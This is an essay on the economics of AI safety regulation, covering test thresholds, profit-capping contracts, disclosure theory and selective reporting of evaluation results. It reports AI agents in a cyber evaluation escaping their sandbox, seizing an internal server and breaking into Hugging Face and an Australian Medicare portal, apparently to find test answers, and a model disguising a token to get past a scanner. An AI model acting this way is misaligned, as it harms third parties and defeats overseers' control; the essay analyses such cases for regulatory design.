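In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let the company choose the size of its trial. They find that a company whose product is worse than the existing one does best to run the smallest trial the regulator permits, because a small trial costs less and chance has more influence on its result. The regulator therefore needs to set a minimum size as well as a threshold. They also count the good products that companies don't submit because the test is strict, which is a particular problem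 for drugs that earn little.

Using public data on approvals in three major drug categories, Hossain and colleagues report that the conventional 5% threshold agrees well with the one they derive from their model at median revenues. That is encouraging for the model, but it doesn't show that the threshold deters anyone, because, as Tetenov points out, the regulator never sees the proposals that its test has deterred. Frontier AI models are more like the most profitable products, where developers are most tempted to apply even if they expect to fail, and a good fit at median revenues is weak evidence about those products.

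### An AI example

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation costs $20 million and deployment is worth $20 billion. C/V is one in a thousand, so the regulator can pass at most 0.1% of unsafe systems if the cost is to deter their developers. Even with a 1% pass rate, an unsafe developer would expect to receive $200 million for the $20 million it spends. At the drug regulator's 5%, it would expect $1 billion.

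The answer depends heavily on V. The limit is about 3% using the earlier rough figures for Anthropic of $50 million for a safety case and $1.7 billion lost by holding a model back.

A pass rate of 0.1% would also be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident of it by trial, a regulator would have to test about 3,000 independent systems that it knew to be unsafe and see all of them fail, and nobody has that many. Drug regulators have an easier task because in a randomised trial the 5% follows from how researchers assign patients to treatments. A safety evaluation has no comparable guarantee, so its pass rate for unsafe systems is mostly a matter of judgement.

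The regulator could instead raise C, the total cost of applying. If the unsafe developer has a 5% chance of passing, C would have to be $1 billion to deter it, so the regulator could add a $980 million fee to the $20 million evaluation. A safe developer with an 80% chance of passing would still expect a net gain of $15 billion. However, the fee would have to vary with market size, because a start-up with $500 million to gain could not pay it.

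### Letting the market grow with the evidence

So far, the regulator has either let the developer sell without limit or not let it sell at all. Bates and colleagues study contracts in which the evidence determines a cap on the developer's profit, so a developer with stronger evidence can sell to a larger market. The regulator chooses the caps so that an unsafe developer's permitted profit, averaged over all the results its test might produce, is at most C.

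Here is a simple version for the $20 million evaluation, with invented probabilities:

| Result of the test | Chance if unsafe | Chance if safe | Permitted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | None |
| Middling | 9% | 30% | $100 million |
| Strong | 1% | 50% | $1.1 billion |

An unsafe developer's average permitted profit is $20 million, with $9 million from the middling result and $11 million from the strong one. This only just covers the cost. A safe developer's average is $580 million.

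Bates and colleagues build such contracts from *e-values*, which are scores for evidence that average at most 1 when the system is unsafe. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet, at fair odds, against the claim that the system is unsafe. A score of 50 means the bet paid $50, which would rarely happen if the claim were true. The permitted profit is the score multiplied by C, and Bates and colleagues prove that every contract that denies unsafe developers a profit has this form. A regulator who knows nothing about how many developers are unsafe and wants the best worst-case guarantee should use one of these contracts.

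The caps also mean that the regulator doesn't need to know V, as it does under the simple C/V rule. In the table, an unsafe developer can't expect more than $20 million whether its market is worth $2 billion or $200 billion. The developer can even choose its own caps, as long as they meet the same condition. A developer with a very large market might give up the $100 million for a middling result in return for a $2 billion cap on a strong one. An unsafe developer would still average $20 million, and a safe one would average $1 billion.

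Safe developers don't have to lose much from the caps, because the score grows exponentially with the amount of data. A developer with a good product can usually earn the right to serve its whole market by paying for a large enough test.

Capping an AI developer's profit may not limit the harm its system causes. This doesn't matter if the developer knows the system is unsafe, because it then stays out. But if it wrongly believes the system is safe and gets a middling result, it may sell only $100 million worth, and one customer could be enough to cause a disaster.

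### Choosing a test to match one's doubts

A developer usually has only a rough idea of whether its system is safe. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) assumes that the developer knows only the probability that its product is bad, which the regulator doesn't know. The paper shows how a regulator can offer a menu of tests, each with its own price and reward, so that the developer's choice reveals what it believes.

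Suppose approval is worth 100. The easier test costs 50, and safe systems pass it 90% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. The harder test costs 25, with pass rates of 60% and 1%. A developer's expected gain depends on how likely it thinks its system is to be unsafe:

| Developer's estimate that its system is unsafe | Gain from easier test | Gain from harder test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.5 | 29.1 | Easier |
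| 40% | 6 | 11.4 | Harder |
| 70% | −19.5 | −6.3 | Neither |

The confident developer pays more for the easier test because it expects to pass and doesn't want a good product to fail by chance. The doubtful one doesn't want to risk 50, so it takes the cheaper, harder test. A regulator who could see their estimates would want them to make the same choices. If the doubtful developer passed the easier test, there would be a 3.6% chance that its system was unsafe, compared with 1.1% if it passed the harder one.

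Shi and colleagues prove that well-designed menus let the regulator do as well as if it knew every developer's estimate, and that these menus can cost it hardly any more than a single contract. However, their full result assumes that the regulator sets the rewards as well as the tests and prices. When the rewards are fixed, the regulator may be unable to tell all the estimates apart or have to pay more to do so. An AI regulator doesn't decide what approval is worth to a developer unless it also caps profits. It might also struggle to explain to the public why companies could pay extra for an easier safety test.

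### Evidence that arrives over time

Developers test repeatedly, looking at the results each time before deciding whether to go on. This seriously weakens an ordinary statistical test, because someone who checks after every batch of data and stops at the first good result will pass far more often than the test's stated error rate.

One version of Bates and colleagues' contracts allowed several rounds of testing, up to a known limit. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (October 2026), Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas removed that limit and let either side stop early. Under their contracts, an unsafe developer can't expect a profit no matter when it stops. The regulator can grant the whole reward at the end or release it in stages as the evidence improves.

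The staged version uses a running score of the evidence. An unsafe system has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching a score of 10, at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 100, and so on. Suppose entry costs $20 million. The regulator could permit $100 million of profit when the score reaches 10 and another $1 billion when it reaches 100. An unsafe developer then expects at most $10 million from each milestone, or $20 million in total, which is no more than the cost of entry. Waiting for a run of lucky results does not raise this limit, because the probabilities hold however long the developer waits.

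In this model the developer pays the whole cost at the start and nothing for further rounds. That fits AI evaluations reasonably well, since building a good test costs far more than running another thousand prompts. But the developer can't give back what it has earned if later results are bad, so the regulator has to be careful about how much it permits at the early milestones.

### Why checklists are hard to enforce

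Singh and colleagues ask which safety rules a regulator could enforce with contracts in which a provider pays an entry fee for a licence whose value depends on its test results. The licences should deter every provider that breaks the rule and none that follows it.

A provider's *evidence distribution* is the probability of each possible test result for its system. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set. A set is convex if any blend of two members is also a member. It is closed if it includes its boundary. For example, if the rule requires a score above 85%, a provider that scores exactly 85% must count as failing.

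Convexity is needed because mixing models averages their expected earnings. Suppose models A and B both break the rule, and a provider using either one can't expect to earn back the entry fee from any licence on offer. A provider that uses each model half the time can't expect to recover the fee either, so any set of licences that deters providers from using A or B alone also deters them from using the mix. If the rule counts the mix as compliant, the regulator can't keep it in the market while deterring both A and B.

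This conflict can't arise when the set is closed and convex. For any compliant provider, the regulator can find a scoring rule for the evidence that gives this provider a higher average score than every non-compliant one. It can then scale the score to set the value of a licence, so that the licence is worth more than the fee to that provider but not to any non-compliant one.

Most checklists break the condition. Imagine a rule under which a model must refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 85% of those about hacking:

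| System | Refuses in biology | Refuses in hacking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | Fails |
| Model B | 80% | 100% | Fails |
| A or B at random for each request | 90% | 90% | Passes |

The provider has passed without improving either model. If model B refuses a would-be hacker, the hacker can ask again until the request goes to model A. The regulator could refuse to license any provider whose results a blend of failing models could produce, but it would also turn away an honest provider whose single model refuses 90% of requests in both areas.

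The same thing happens with longer lists, because a provider that misses any one item fails overall. The systems that fail a given item may form a convex set, but the union of several such sets usually isn't convex. This matters for AI because a typical safety framework sets thresholds for several dangerous capabilities, and exceeding any of them is a problem.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a weighted average, which does satisfy the condition. If the rule required an average refusal rate above 90%, models A and B and the blend would all fail. But a model that refused every biology request and only 82% of the hacking ones would pass, so a high refusal rate in one area could offset a low one in the other.

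The theorem may be less of a problem for checklists in practice than it seems. It assumes that a licence depends on a single draw from the evidence distribution. A regulator that can run thousands of independent prompts can measure both refusal rates, fail models A and B almost every time, and pass almost every provider that clears both thresholds comfortably. Providers just above both thresholds could still fail either one by chance. More prompts won't settle whether a blend of two failing models should pass, because its refusal rates match the honest provider's. The regulator could check for blending by asking whether the provider switches between models, or by sending the same request many times.

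Singh and colleagues tried out their ideas in three small experiments:

- In a simulation with three prohibited evidence distributions, a provider switched among them at random. A regulator that checked its results against each of the three separately gave it a licence. A regulator that also checked against every blend of the three did not.
- Two image classifiers had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model that researchers had trained to avoid this shortcut reached the cap, and an ordinarily trained model never earned back its fee.
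- A rule required that the rates at which a model gave a positive prediction for two groups differ by less than 0.6. The regulator's statistic overstated the gap, so simulated providers took part only when their gap was about 0.45 or smaller. The paper describes a provider with a gap of 0.5 as non-compliant, although by its own threshold that provider complies.

These experiments show that the contracts can work as the mathematics predicts, but no real company had to decide whether to enter. The regulator in the bird experiment could also define the prohibited results from a bad model it already had, an advantage that an AI regulator would lack.

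The two bird models differed mainly on the hard photos, such as waterbirds on land. Their results on the easy photos were nearly the same, so a test of only easy photos would hardly have separated them, whatever the fee.

### What the developer and the test must be like

All of these schemes deter a developer only if it knows, at least roughly, how likely it is to pass. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know for certain whether a drug works. Tetenov shows that, under some further assumptions, the C/V rule still works for an uncertain company as long as the regulator would have accepted the company's beliefs had it known them. An overconfident developer will enter anyway, and some developers may prefer not to find out their chances. A test has an advantage over a costly document in these cases, because a test that only 5% of unsafe systems pass will still stop 19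 out of 20 overconfident developers with unsafe systems.

The developer's attitude to risk matters less. Bates and colleagues show that a contract that deters unsafe developers who care only about average profit also deters risk-averse unsafe developers, although it may deter some risk-averse developers with safe systems too.

Approval must also be valuable to the developer. If a developer can deploy its system after failing the test, the result has little effect on its profits. The regulator therefore needs an *approval gate*, a rule that forbids deployment until the regulator, or a body it licenses, accepts the developer's evidence.

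The developer must not be able to repeat the test in private and submit only the best result. Tetenov points out that if a company with a bad product expects to lose money on one trial, it also expects to lose money on many, because it pays the full cost each time. But a second run of an AI evaluation can be much cheaper than the first. In the $20 billion example with a pass rate of 0.1%, each extra attempt is worth $20 million to an unsafe developer, so it would pay $1 million for one.

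Finally, the test must track the real risk. A drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug improve, which is close to what the regulator wants to know. An AI evaluation measures how a model behaves during the evaluation, but the model may be dangerous in ways the evaluation doesn't cover. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed the behaviour of a model that disguised an authentication token to get past a scanner. The pass rate of unsafe systems is also an average over many kinds of fault. If a developer knows that the test doesn't check for its system's fault, it expects to pass about as often as a safe developer does, and a stricter threshold will not deter it.

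## What silence reveals, and what developers choose not to find out

A developer that knows its system has a fault the official test doesn't cover can pass without lying by leaving the fault out of its documents. Suppose the penalties for false statements are harsh enough that nobody lies, but developers can choose what to mention. Two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions the regulator would still learn everything the developers know.

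### Why silence can mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say "at least six" or say nothing, but can't lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this and so states the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise finds that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

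This process is called *unravelling*. Suppose five developers have taken the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The regulator knows what the five scores are but not who got which, and it lets each developer sell in proportion to the score it expects that developer to have. If all five stay silent, it expects 50 from each of them, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by disclosing. That lowers the average of those who remain:

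| Still silent | Average score | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The developer with a score of 10 can stay silent, but the regulator now knows its score anyway. This doesn't have to happen in stages, because everyone can work out the result in advance.

In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when the seller has no competitors to force the truth out. If frontier AI worked like this, a regulator could take "the model refused at least 70% of dangerous requests" to mean exactly 70%, and a safety case that didn't mention cyberattacks to mean that the model was as bad as it could be in that respect.

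But the claims have to be specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim. Where quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty instead, as with the used car, and Grossman shows that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full one. But an AI developer would find it hard to honour a full warranty against catastrophe.

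Unravelling also depends on the developer gaining from every improvement in the regulator's estimate, but an approval gate gives only a yes or a no. Suppose the regulator approves any system it expects to score at least 40. If nobody discloses, the average of 50 gets all five systems approved, including the two that scored 30 and 10, and no developer has a reason to disclose. The regulator can avoid this by refusing anyone who stays silent. The developers with 90, 70 and 50 will then disclose, and the other two can't get approval either way. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer in the same way.

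### Why developers get away with silence

The buyers in Grossman's example know that the seller has counted the apples, but a regulator often can't be sure that a developer has run a particular test. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that this doubt lets people with bad news hide it by staying silent, because they look the same as people with no news.

Suppose 50 of 100 developers haven't run the test, and the other 50 have, with ten getting each of the five scores. The untested systems would score 50 on average. If the 20 developers with scores of 10 and 30 stay silent, the regulator sees 70 silent developers whose average is about 41. Developers that scored 50 or more disclose because their scores are above that average, while a developer that scored 10 is treated as if it had scored 41. If only ten of the 100 were untested, the only tested developers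 to stay silent would be those that scored 10, and the silent group would average about 24. The regulator can therefore learn more from silence if it first establishes who has run the test.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses as well as sellers. Unravelling fails when the listener is unsure of both the facts and whether the speaker knows them.

Companies that sell evaluations may benefit from this doubt. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a profit-maximising certifier with a regulator that wants the market to be as well informed as possible. The certifier serves only some sellers and leaves the rest uninformed, as in Dye's model, so some sellers with bad results can hide among them. The regulator would choose a less precise test that more sellers take, because silence is then harder to excuse. For AI, this suggests that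 a rough test of every frontier model could reveal more than a precise test that half the developers skip.

Disclosure can also be expensive, a case Boyan Jovanovic studied in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). Suppose the five developers from the earlier example have all taken the test, and disclosing a score costs 25. The developers with 90 and 70 still disclose. The other three average 30, and the one with 50 would have only 25 left after paying to disclose, so it stays silent. Unravelling stops there, and the regulator can no longer tell a mediocre system from a terrible one.

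Publishing a test score costs almost nothing, but publishing the details behind it can reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. A regulator can lower this cost by accepting the details in confidence. If disclosure cost 5 instead of 25, every developer except the one with 10 would disclose.

The threat of lawsuits for hiding bad news can change what investors infer from a company's silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that this threat leads companies to disclose less good news, because investors who think a company would have had to reveal bad news already find its silence reassuring. The paper concludes that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors. A regulator interpreting an AI developer's silence would similarly need to know which omissions the developer could be penalized for.

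### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

Even if every developer has the information and can disclose it for free, the regulator has to be suspicious enough of those that stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory with pairs of players. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

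Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Silence benefited senders because receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Suppose, for example, that senders hide 1s and 2s equally often, so the hidden numbers average 1.5, but receivers who see no report guess 2. A sender with a 1 gets a guess that is one point too high, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing by staying silent. As long as receivers keep guessing 2, neither sender has a reason to report.

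A professional regulator should be more suspicious than a player in a laboratory game, but it may get less feedback. It sees only a few frontier models a year and may never find out what their developers left out. The players also knew that there was a number and that the sender had seen it, while a regulator reading a 200-page safety case may not notice that a hazard is missing. A standard list of questions would help, since a blank answer is much easier to spot than a missing paragraph.

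### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Regulators could require developers to disclose everything they know, but developers may then choose to find out less. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

Suppose a developer hasn't tested its system yet, the five scores are equally likely, and the test costs 5. The regulator again lets the developer sell in proportion to its expected score, and can't see whether the developer has run the test.

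If disclosure is voluntary, a developer can test in private and publish the result only if it helps. Suppose the regulator treated silence as a score of 50. The developer would publish a 90 or a 70 and otherwise say nothing, so it would get 62 on average, or 57 after paying for the test. That beats the 50 it would get without testing, so every developer would test. The regulator can anticipate this, so it will assume that a silent developer scored badly, and the scores unravel as before. The regulator learns all the scores, and developers end up with 45 on average after paying for the test.

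Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have, and they obey. A silent developer can't have run the test, so the regulator gives it 50. Testing would also bring 50 on average, but it costs 5, so nobody tests. Each developer is 5 better off than under voluntary disclosure, but the regulator learns nothing about any of them.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a less extreme case in which learning about a product's risks costs some firms more than others. Firms can also use what they learn to set prices, so some investigate even when they must publish the result. But fewer do so than under voluntary disclosure, where a firm can withhold bad news. They find that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads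 them to collect more and so to reveal good news more often.

This advantage of voluntary disclosure is smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator worried about a catastrophe most needs to hear bad news. Still, a developer that finds a fault and doesn't disclose it may at least fix it, which it couldn't do if it had never looked.

The choice of rule also matters less if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. In the model, customers then get full compensation and don't care about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This helps little when the harm is too large for a developer to pay for.

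Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to a duty to disclose. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to collect information, and that it is better to require sellers to disclose. Some of what a seller learns only gets it a better price, without making anything more valuable. In the example above, a test would be wasteful if it improved the regulator's decisions by less than the 5 it costs.

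The discouraging effect is therefore not always bad, but it probably is for dangerous AI systems. Their hazards can harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and the developer's price doesn't reflect those people's losses. The developer therefore already has too little reason to look for hazards, and a disclosure law makes looking even less attractive.

Developers usually have some idea of how a test will go. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have different beliefs about their own risks, customers should think worse of a firm that chooses not to investigate. Likewise, because confident developers take the test and worried ones avoid it, a regulator can learn something from a refusal. But this advance knowledge also weakens the case for relying on a duty to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more about their assets before investigating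 them, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal.

### Requiring the search as well as the result

If a duty to publish encourages developers not to test, the rule should also specify what they must test. In the example with five scores, a compulsory test costs each developer 5, and the regulator learns every score, so developers can no longer stay ignorant or pretend to be. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how firms look for risks, it should require them to disclose what they find. But they doubt that a government can do this, because regulators know too little.

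Their examples are from much simpler products than AI. US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check that a mattress resists a certain flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or find out whether the smoke is toxic. A manufacturer can therefore follow these rules without knowing how well the brakes work for a heavier rider or whether a burning mattress gives off poisonous smoke.

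An AI regulator would leave bigger gaps, since nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do. This is one reason Buhl and colleagues prefer to let developers justify their own choice of tests. But a developer that chooses freely can avoid the tests it expects to fail. A reasonable compromise is to prescribe a minimum set of tests and require the developer to explain how it looked for other hazards. The developer should also have to list every test it ran, since otherwise it could report only the best results.

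Some theoretical work supports setting the minimum higher than developers would. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller that doesn't know its product's quality and can pay for a test. They find that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A planner could raise the certification standard to make the market better informed and reduce total spending on testing.

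Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that compulsory testing can make society better or worse off. It gives firms a reason to improve their products, because they know the results will become public. A developer that expects a compulsory test for hacking ability might put more work into the model's safeguards beforehand.

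### What OpenAI knew about two break-ins

None of these rules can make a developer disclose information it doesn't have. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI was testing in a sandbox how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Working as agents, the models escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by AI agents. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

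OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials it had found while investigating, and concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the company didn't make the connection until it contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

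If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July what it knew about the attack, an honest answer would have described the company as a possible victim. A larger fine for hiding information wouldn't have produced a better one. (This timeline relies mostly on OpenAI's own account, although its question to Hugging Face would have been an odd thing to ask if it already knew.)

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed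 the weaknesses it had found. The leaders handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

A requirement to report near misses, like the one Kolt and colleagues recommend, could have revealed the events of 5 July before the attack on Hugging Face. The report would have covered the events of late May only if its author had asked the right team. A regulator that wants to know what a company knows should therefore require the author to question staff and search the logs, because a senior manager can honestly sign a document with errors that a junior engineer could have corrected.

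The scope of an outside review can also leave things out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That excluded all the earlier warnings. OpenAI described these in its own report, so a reader who assumed that the narrow scope concealed the worst would have been too suspicious in this case. But readers have only the company's account of what happened before 7 July.

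The second break-in happened before the attack on Hugging Face but came to light later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records. The company discovered the break-in only in August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old training and evaluation activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

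For the first 55 days OpenAI had nothing to disclose, and for the next 29 it knew and didn't tell the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a complete account. It accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, but the government couldn't have distinguished its silence from concealment. It also had no reason to be suspicious, because it didn't know that anything had happened.

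A deadline for preliminary reports would have shortened the 29 days, and Australia is planning AI safety legislation for 2027. The 55 days would be harder to shorten, because a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident gives it no reason to look for one. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its records, so a rule requiring regular searches might have led it to find the break-in sooner.

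Other people may also know what the developer doesn't. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and a regulator that collected reports from victims could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs. The Australian government could not have filed such a report, because its systems had failed to detect the break-in.

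## How developers can inflate or select their evidence

OpenAI couldn't report break-ins it hadn't discovered. A developer that does know its system's weaknesses can hide them without staying silent, because it also produces most of the evidence that the regulator reads. Suppose its model too often helps people who want to break into computers, and the regulator asks for the results of a refusal test. Without writing a false sentence, the developer could:

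- run the test many times and report the best result
- train the model on questions like the ones in the test
- choose a favourable scope, such as short conversations only, or favourable assumptions
- put the bad result on page 740 of a thousand-page document.

A regulator can often correct for these methods if it knows how far the developer went, but usually it doesn't know.

### Reporting the best of many runs

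Suppose an unsafe system passes a test 10% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times in private and the results are independent, there is a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance that every run fails, and so a 65% chance that the system passes at least once. With 20 runs, that chance rises to 88%. To keep the chance of at least one pass at 10% when developers get ten tries, the regulator would need a test that unsafe systems pass only about 1% of the time.

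Repeating a safety test may not catch more unsafe systems, because the results may not be independent. If 10% of unsafe systems pass because they have a fault that the test misses, they will pass every time and the rest will always fail, so repeating the test doesn't help. Repetition helps a lot if unsafe systems pass by chance, depending on which questions come up. A developer can also test ten slightly different versions of its model, which makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance.

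A numerical example shows what the regulator loses. Suppose safe systems score 70 on average and unsafe ones 60, and luck moves each result up or down along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| What the developer reports | Pass mark | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 72.8 | 10% | 39% |
| Best of ten, and the regulator doesn't know | 72.8 | 65% | 99% |
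| Best of ten, and the regulator knows | 83.1 | 10% | 63% |
| Average of all ten | 64.1 | 10% | 97% |

If half of all systems are unsafe, about 20% of those that pass on a single run are unsafe. If developers secretly report the best of ten runs, about 40% of those that pass are unsafe, but the regulator still believes the share is 20%.

The third row illustrates a more surprising result, from *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021). The paper finds that the best results from a larger batch can give an evaluator more information than random results, as long as the evaluator knows about the selection. In the example, luck nearly always raises the best of ten runs, by about 15 points on average, and it varies much less than the luck in a single run. The regulator can raise the pass mark to allow for this luck and still admit more safe systems than before.

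Selection makes a test worse at separating safe systems from unsafe ones when extreme luck is more common. If the luck follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve, the best of ten runs varies more than a single run. With the same ten-point gap between safe and unsafe systems, and a pass mark that admits 10% of the unsafe ones, 27% of safe systems pass on one run and 25% on the best of ten. Di Tillio and colleagues identify a distribution between these two, the Gumbel, for which selection makes no difference. Luck in a score that averages thousands of separate prompts probably follows something close to a bell curve, so known selection may often do no harm in AI tests.

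But the regulator has to know how many times the developer ran the test. If it sets the pass mark at 83.1 because it expects ten runs, and the developer does 100, unsafe systems again pass 65% of the time. This pass mark also penalizes an honest developer who runs the test only once, because even a safe system then passes only about 10% of the time.

Di Tillio and colleagues also find that, even with a bell curve, an evaluator is worse off if it sees only the results above a fixed cut-off. A developer creates this situation by rerunning a test until its system passes. If reruns are free, every system with any chance of passing eventually does, and the regulator learns nothing from the pass. The last row of the table shows that seeing all ten results is better than seeing any of these selections, which is another reason to make developers list every run.

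### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies have selected results in this way on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks the models by a score based on the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. It counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. According to the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

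To measure the role of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other developers' models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise, but a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

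The size of the real advantage is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation, but its summary gives a gain of about 100 points in the best score from ten variants, while the fuller description gives about 50 points from 20. The gain depends on the spread of scores in the simulation, which LMArena says the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the result, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it.

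The two sides also disagree about fairness. The researchers call private testing an undisclosed policy that benefited a few companies. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any company can submit as many variants as the system has room for. But if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promises to mark its model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

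LMArena also defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best model. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if the testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". They have a point when the variants really differ. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the safest has done what a regulator would want. But if the chosen version scored best only by luck, its score will fall on new questions.

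New votes keep arriving on Chatbot Arena, so the effect of early luck on a model's score shrinks. A safety case reports results from before the release, and no later data corrects them for luck. The regulator could get the same benefit by requiring one final run, on new questions, of the exact version that the developer intends to deploy. But this wouldn't remove the effect of training the model on similar questions.

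### Tuning the system to the test

Singh, Nan and colleagues also measured how much a company can gain by training on a test's questions. They trained versions of a model with the same budget but different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then scored them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of its training data. The extra data did little for its performance on other tasks.

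LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a different test from Chatbot Arena, with a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. This weakens the claim about the leaderboard, but the lesson for regulators still applies because many safety tests are more like ArenaHard than like a live vote.

Repeated testing also gives a company data for tuning its models, because it sees the prompts that users send to them. When the researchers went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Over the study period, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. A regulator that lets developers retake a test with the same questions would be letting them prepare for those questions.

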